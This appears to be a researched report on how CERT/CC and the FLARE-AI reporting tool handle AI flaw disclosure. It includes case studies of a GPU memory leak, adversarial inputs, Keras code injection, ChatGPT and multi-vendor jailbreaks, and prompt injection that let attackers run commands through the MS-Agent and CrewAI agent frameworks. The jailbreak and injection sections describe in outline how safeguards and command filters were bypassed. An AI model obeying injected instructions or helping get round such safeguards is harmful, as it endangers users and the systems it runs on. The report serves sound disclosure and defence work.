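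The SEI's argument is strongest for flaws that an attacker could use to steal data or take control of a system. It is weaker for reports of biased or unsafe answers, where the parties may agree on what the model did but disagree about whether it should have done it. A panel could help in those cases, provided the vendor had said in advance how the model should behave and was willing to accept the panel's decision.

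### From FLARE-AI to VINCE

FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect the two approaches. It accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw but sends each one to organizations that might want it, including CERT/CC. McIlvenny and Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, co-wrote the paper about it with others. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

Before designing the FLARE-AI form, the team compared 12 existing reporting systems. CERT/CC's was one of only three that allowed anonymous reports and one of two that asked about public disclosure, which coordinators consider essential for setting priorities. But it had 13 required fields, whereas FLARE-AI has 6, out of up to 30 in all. AI researchers were also often unaware that they could report to CERT/CC.

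A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

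The reporter then identifies the system, describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence and plans for publication. In one field, the reporter states which policy the flaw violates. The paper's sample report describes an attack that recovered part of a commercial model's internal design. The reporter cites an "implicit expectation" that such details stay secret, which is close to CERT/CC's idea of an implicit security policy.

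FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download without sending it to anyone. If the reporter wants to share it, the system suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, such as CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harms that have already happened. The reporter makes the final selection. Developers can receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only public information, which should help prevent one recipient from breaking an embargo that another is trying to keep.

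FLARE-AI can convert a report to CERT/CC's format, and Strom built its connection to VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review the report. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build the model into their own products). CERT/CC can then assign a CVE ID and publish a vulnerability note.

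McIlvenny thinks the main benefit is the search for other affected products. Someone who finds a flaw in one model usually does not check whether other companies' models share it. CERT/CC can ask those companies through VINCE, as it does in other multiparty cases. Sending a report through FLARE-AI does not guarantee this help, since CERT/CC still decides which cases to take.

The route from FLARE-AI to VINCE is very new. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was then still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations, which they did not name. Carnegie Mellon's article describes VINCE as one of the connected pathways but gives no count of reports that have arrived this way. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so a count would probably have to come from CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues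 leave to future work the question of whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### What AI vendors are willing to accept

Once CERT/CC accepts a report, it still has to persuade the vendor to deal with it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), by Piao and colleagues, suggests how often this might be difficult. It examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and compared the vendors' positions with academic research and reports of real incidents. It classed 46 (17 percent) as proactive about AI flaws, 115 (44 percent) as silent on them and 103 (39 percent) as restrictive.

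A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still accept AI reports under its general terms, or may never have thought about them. A coordinator has to find out case by case whether the vendor's security team will consider a model's behavior its responsibility. Vendors with restrictive policies are a clearer problem, because they may tell CERT/CC that the reported behavior is out of scope.

Vendors that accept AI reports often divide them among several channels. Longpre and colleagues found that Google lists four categories of prompt attack (attacks through the text or other input given to a model) but accepts only three in its vulnerability program and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities and another for objectionable content, and the two can overlap. A reporter who chooses the wrong channel may conclude that the company is not interested.

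A vendor's refusal to recognize a vulnerability does not necessarily end a case. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined, an owner's acknowledgment was enough to establish a vulnerability, but CERT/CC could still assign a CVE ID over the owner's denial if it found a violation of the security policy. However, CERT/CC cannot repair a model that runs on the vendor's servers, and the model's users have no patch to install.

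Piao and colleagues also found that policies don't match incidents. Vendors and researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the real incidents in the study involved unsafe content. Many of these would fall outside CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability unless someone could show that they also violated a security policy.

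## What the published AI cases show

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* held roughly 3,750 notes in the fall of 2026. It has no category for AI, so readers have to identify AI cases by their titles. CERT/CC published 15 notes between September 8 and October 1, 2026, and four concerned AI software: MLflow, which developers use to manage their models; Kotaemon, for asking questions about documents; Seer, an AI debugging tool from Sentry; and ExLlamaV3, for running language models. Four of the 15 notes it published from January 14 to July 11, 2025, also concerned AI. AI's share was the same in both periods, but CERT/CC published the 2025 notes over almost six months and the 2026 notes in less than one.

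Published notes cover only some of the AI reports CERT/CC receives. Outsiders cannot see how many reports it declined, or how many accepted cases failed or ended in a fix without a published note. Flaws that a reporter and a vendor settle between themselves may never reach CERT/CC, so the published cases probably overrepresent difficult vendors.

Seven notes, which are not a random sample, cover very different kinds of AI flaw:

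| Case | What fails | Published | Vendors' statuses | CVE ID | Fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (VU#425163) | Altered inputs fool a classifier | March 19, 2020 | No vendors listed | None | None known |
| LeftoverLocals (VU#446598) | Graphics chips leak data between programs | January 16, 2024 | 5 Affected, 6 Not Affected, 1 blank | CVE-2023-4969 | For some devices |
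| Keras (VU#253266) | A model file can run hidden code | April 16, 2024 | Google: Not Affected | CVE-2024-3660 | Yes |
| ChatGPT (VU#733789) | Users can get past the safeguards | January 30, 2025 | OpenAI: Unknown | None | Yes |
| Several chatbots (VU#667211) | Users can get past the safeguards | April 25, 2025 | DeepSeek: Not Affected by one of two flaws; 6 others Unknown | None | From some vendors |
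| MS-Agent (VU#431821) | An AI agent runs an attacker's commands | March 2, 2026 | ModelScope: Unknown | CVE-2026-2256 | No |
| CrewAI (VU#221883) | Attackers run code and read files through an AI agent | March 30, 2026 | CrewAI: Affected | Four | Not for all four flaws |

### LeftoverLocals

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing for AI models. A program running on a GPU keeps the values it needs most often in local memory, a small, fast storage area. Some GPUs did not clear this memory when a program finished, so the next program could read the data left there, even if that data belonged to another user. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered the flaw, which the company named LeftoverLocals.

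Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a demonstration in which an attacker eavesdropped on another user's conversation with a language model on an AMD GPU they shared. The attacker's program repeatedly copied the GPU's local memory, about 5.5 MB each time, or 181 MB over a single query. That was enough to identify which openly available model the victim was using. The attacker could then download the model and calculate its response from only the values entering its last layer, about 4 KB. The recovered response had a few wrong, missing or repeated words.

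The researchers made this somewhat easier by replacing one routine in the victim's software with a more standard version. An attacker also has to run a program on the victim's machine. Large cloud providers are unlikely to let customers share a GPU in this way, and web browsers appeared safe because they clear the memory themselves. But Trail of Bits observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, where the attack needed no special privileges.

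The case ran for a little over four months:

- **September 8, 2023:** Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC.
- **September 11:** CERT/CC acknowledged the report, began contacting vendors and set a preliminary disclosure date of December 11.
- **September 14 and 15:** AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the case.
- **September 22:** The Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for GPUs, received the report.
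- **September 29:** NVIDIA replied that the flaw did not affect its devices.
- **November 22:** Trail of Bits extended the embargo to January 16 because vendors wanted more time.
- **January 11, 2024:** Trail of Bits learned that Qualcomm had a patch for some devices. Google said that ChromeOS updates due on January 16 would protect devices with AMD and Qualcomm chips.
- **January 13:** Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes.
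- **January 14:** Google reported that it had found the flaw on some GPUs from Imagination Technologies.
- **January 16:** CERT/CC and Trail of Bits published.

The preliminary publication date already allowed about twice CERT/CC's usual 45 days, and publication came 130 days after the report. Trail of Bits says vendors had 125 days, presumably counting from when CERT/CC first contacted them.

The extra time did not produce a complete fix. AMD had answered within a week but was still looking for a remedy when the embargo ended. According to its bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD later created an operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears data between them. Until vendors had fixes, the main defense was to rewrite every GPU program to erase its own local memory. Few users could have done this, because the code is often deep inside libraries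 other people wrote.

Apple was the hardest company to reach. CERT/CC tried several times, but Trail of Bits heard nothing from Apple until three days before publication. (The Trail of Bits account also says that Apple never responded, which may be left over from an earlier draft.) The researchers had retested Apple's devices on January 10. An older iPad Air seemed to be patched, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Apple's statement for CERT/CC mentions only the fixes in the M3 and A17, so owners of older devices could not tell from it whether they were safe.

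Coordination also gave the researchers information they did not have. They had tested 11 devices from seven vendors and seen the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Their Imagination device did not leak, but Google, which joined the case later, found others that did. Imagination had released a fix to its customers in December. The researchers also saw suspicious-looking leftover data on Arm's GPUs, but Arm examined it and concluded that it came from the same process. Khronos introduced the researchers to people at several of the affected vendors. Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, a connection that most people who report vulnerabilities would not have.

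The resulting vendor list has gaps, despite the size of the effort. In the machine-readable version of its note, CERT/CC marks AMD, Apple, Imagination, Red Hat and the Android Open Source Project as Affected. Qualcomm is missing, although the first sentence of the note names it as affected. A company that relied on the list to check its phones would have overlooked Qualcomm's chips. Google is listed without a status.

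Some of the Not Affected entries also have problems. Microsoft is listed, but it said the behavior was "by design", not that its products lacked it. Vivante Health is listed too, probably because someone confused it with Vivante, which designs graphics chips. The entries for Arm, Intel and NVIDIA match what the researchers found, although Intel never replied to the researchers, who tested only a small number of devices.

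Such a case can stay open in Red Hat's records for more than a year. Keshri (2023) opened Red Hat's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, on December 4, 2023, during the embargo. The entry still had the status "NEW" when it was last modified in September 2025. Red Hat may have been leaving the matter to AMD, whose hardware the entry concerns.

### Gradient descent

Four researchers, including Householder and Spring, wrote the note on the gradient descent flaw from published academic work, some of it years old. No one had reported the flaw to CERT/CC in the usual way. Spring and colleagues used the note as the starting point for their thought experiment about CVE IDs.

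CERT/CC defines the flaw mathematically. If a neural network gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find another input, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than some small amount *ε* but gets a different label, *y′*, that the attacker chooses. The search takes seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. In one of the note's examples, people fooled facial recognition by wearing specially made eyeglass frames. In another, stickers on the road of a closed course made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

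CERT/CC did not notify any vendors because the note was about a general problem rather than a particular product. It could hardly have listed every affected vendor anyway, since companies tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use. The note is therefore a public warning and involved no coordinated disclosure. Its CVSS score is 0 only because nobody filled in the metrics.

There was also nothing to patch. CERT/CC recommended training models on altered inputs of this kind and adding other protections around the model. Such training makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. CERT/CC also warned that some other proposed defenses fail once the attacker knows about them.

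### Keras

Keras is a widely used library for building neural networks. One of its building blocks, the Lambda layer, lets a developer put any Python code inside a model. The code is saved with the model and can run on the computer of anyone who loads it, so an attacker could add malicious code to a popular model and share the altered copy.

Google did not consider this a vulnerability. The security documentation for TensorFlow, which Keras works with, already warned that models are in effect programs and that running an untrusted one is like running untrusted code. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) responds that many newer developers download models from public sites and may not know this, and may assume that a model only calculates predictions. In CERT/CC's terms, the behavior complied with Google's explicit security policy but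 violated users' implicit one.

CERT/CC published the note, which credits no outside reporter, 97 days after notifying Google. It assigned a CVE ID over Google's objection, "to make it actionable for users". The recommended action was to upgrade to version 2.13, which was already available and by default refused to load Lambda layers from files in the newest Keras format. It did not check files in older formats this way, so upgrading alone would not have protected someone who loaded an old model.

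Google's status is Not Affected, which is in tension with CERT/CC's guidance that the label is hard to justify when users need to do something. CERT/CC left the status unchanged and explained the disagreement in an addendum.

Similar flaws have since appeared in Keras. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* describes a way to run an attacker's code through a different kind of layer in version 3.13.0, even with safe mode on. Red Hat's *CVE 2026 12481* again concerns the Lambda layer, in programs that do not explicitly turn safe mode on. CERT/CC's broader advice to load models only from trusted sources has therefore remained more useful than its advice to upgrade.

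### Chatbot safeguards

Two notes from 2025 concern jailbreaks, ways of getting a chatbot to produce content that its safeguards should block. David Kuszmar reported one that worked on ChatGPT. CERT/CC's staff reproduced it and notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024. Forty-five days later, they published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by then.

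CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking it for disclosing the findings, but the vendor section lower on the same page doesn't reflect this. It lists OpenAI's status as Unknown, followed by the standard line that CERT/CC has received no statement.

Kuszmar and another reporter, Jacob Liddle, then each found a jailbreak that worked on many companies' chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services. Almost identical wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

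CERT/CC contacted five of the companies 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before, and X 17 days before. Microsoft, whose Copilot is among the eight services, is not in the vendor section. CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services, but the only statement in the record is from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek replied that the report described "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said that the model had invented some of the apparently confidential details in the example. It promised to keep improving its protections, and its status for that jailbreak is Not Affected. As in the Keras case, the disagreement was over whether the behavior was a vulnerability, though DeepSeek accepted that it was undesirable.

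CERT/CC assigned no CVE ID in either case and does not explain why. A likely reason is that users of these services have no update to install.

### AI agents and model servers

In 2026 CERT/CC published several notes on AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, opening files and using other software. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent reads, such as a document it is summarizing.

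Itamar Yochpaz reported that an attacker could use this method to run commands through MS-Agent, a framework for building agents. The framework checked commands against a list of forbidden ones, but attackers could disguise a command to get past the filter. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) appeared 46 days after CERT/CC notified the vendor, ModelScope, which provided neither a patch nor a statement. Snyk, a security company, now advises users to upgrade to version 1.6.0 in its database entry, *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026). CERT/CC has not revised its note since the day it came out, so anyone who relies on it will think there is still no fix.

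CrewAI, another agent framework, was supposed to run code inside Docker, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer. If Docker was unavailable, CrewAI switched to a weaker form of isolation that an attacker could escape. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported this flaw, along with others that exposed local files and internal web services.

CrewAI had 84 days before CERT/CC published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). By then CrewAI had responded to two of the four flaws and was planning changes. On May 20, 51 days after publication, it announced that it had fixed all four. It had removed the code-running tool entirely and added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 other tools. CERT/CC added this statement to the note the same day but left the earlier text in place, so the note now includes both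 the announcement and a warning that no complete patch exists.

These two cases support the SEI's view that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. An attacker gets in by manipulating a language model, but the damage depends on weak filters and poor isolation, which security teams have dealt with for decades. The vendors could fix those weaknesses without making the model harder to manipulate.

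SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, has been the subject of five notes in less than five months. Igor Stepansky reported the flaws in the March 12 note, and CERT/CC now says version 0.5.10 fixes them. The project's maintainers then did not respond during coordination of the flaw CERT/CC published on April 20, the three in its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published on May 18, or the one it published on July 16.

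On July 30, CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without a patch, and said its attempts to coordinate had failed. Attackers could exploit most of them without logging in, and the six included ways to take over a server and steal the model on it. Publishing the flaws gave users a chance to cut off outside access to their servers, but attackers could read the same notes.

### Fixes, CVE IDs and missing statements

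In the seven cases in the table, CERT/CC assigned CVE IDs when people had the affected product themselves, such as a chip, a library or an agent framework. They could look up the ID and install a fix if there was one. CERT/CC assigned none for the chatbots, which only the vendors could change, or for gradient descent, which nobody could fix. Flaws that involved a model's behavior could still receive IDs, as in both agent frameworks, where prompt injection was the way in.

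A list of affected vendors was useful mainly when it included versions. Users who see "Keras before 2.13" know to upgrade from those versions, whereas "Apple: Affected" covers both a MacBook that still leaked and newer ones that did not. For the chatbots, a list could be out of date as soon as a company changed its service, and outsiders could have found out only by repeating the jailbreak.

Longer embargoes did not reliably lead to better fixes. OpenAI dealt with its jailbreak within 45 days, while AMD had no remedy after four months and CrewAI finished its fix only after publication. The Keras fix existed before CERT/CC contacted Google. How hard the flaw was to fix and whether the vendor wanted to fix it seem to have mattered more than the deadline.

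The six notes that list vendors contain 23 vendor entries, only seven of which include a statement. Five of the seven are from LeftoverLocals, where several hardware companies could report that they had a fix or did not need one. The other five notes have 11 entries but only two statements, one from DeepSeek and one from CrewAI. Some vendors without a statement still responded in other ways. AMD linked to its own bulletin, OpenAI's reply is elsewhere in the note, and CERT/CC summarized Google's position on Keras. Of the 16 entries without a statement, only ModelScope's is for a vendor that CERT/CC clearly describes as having provided nothing.
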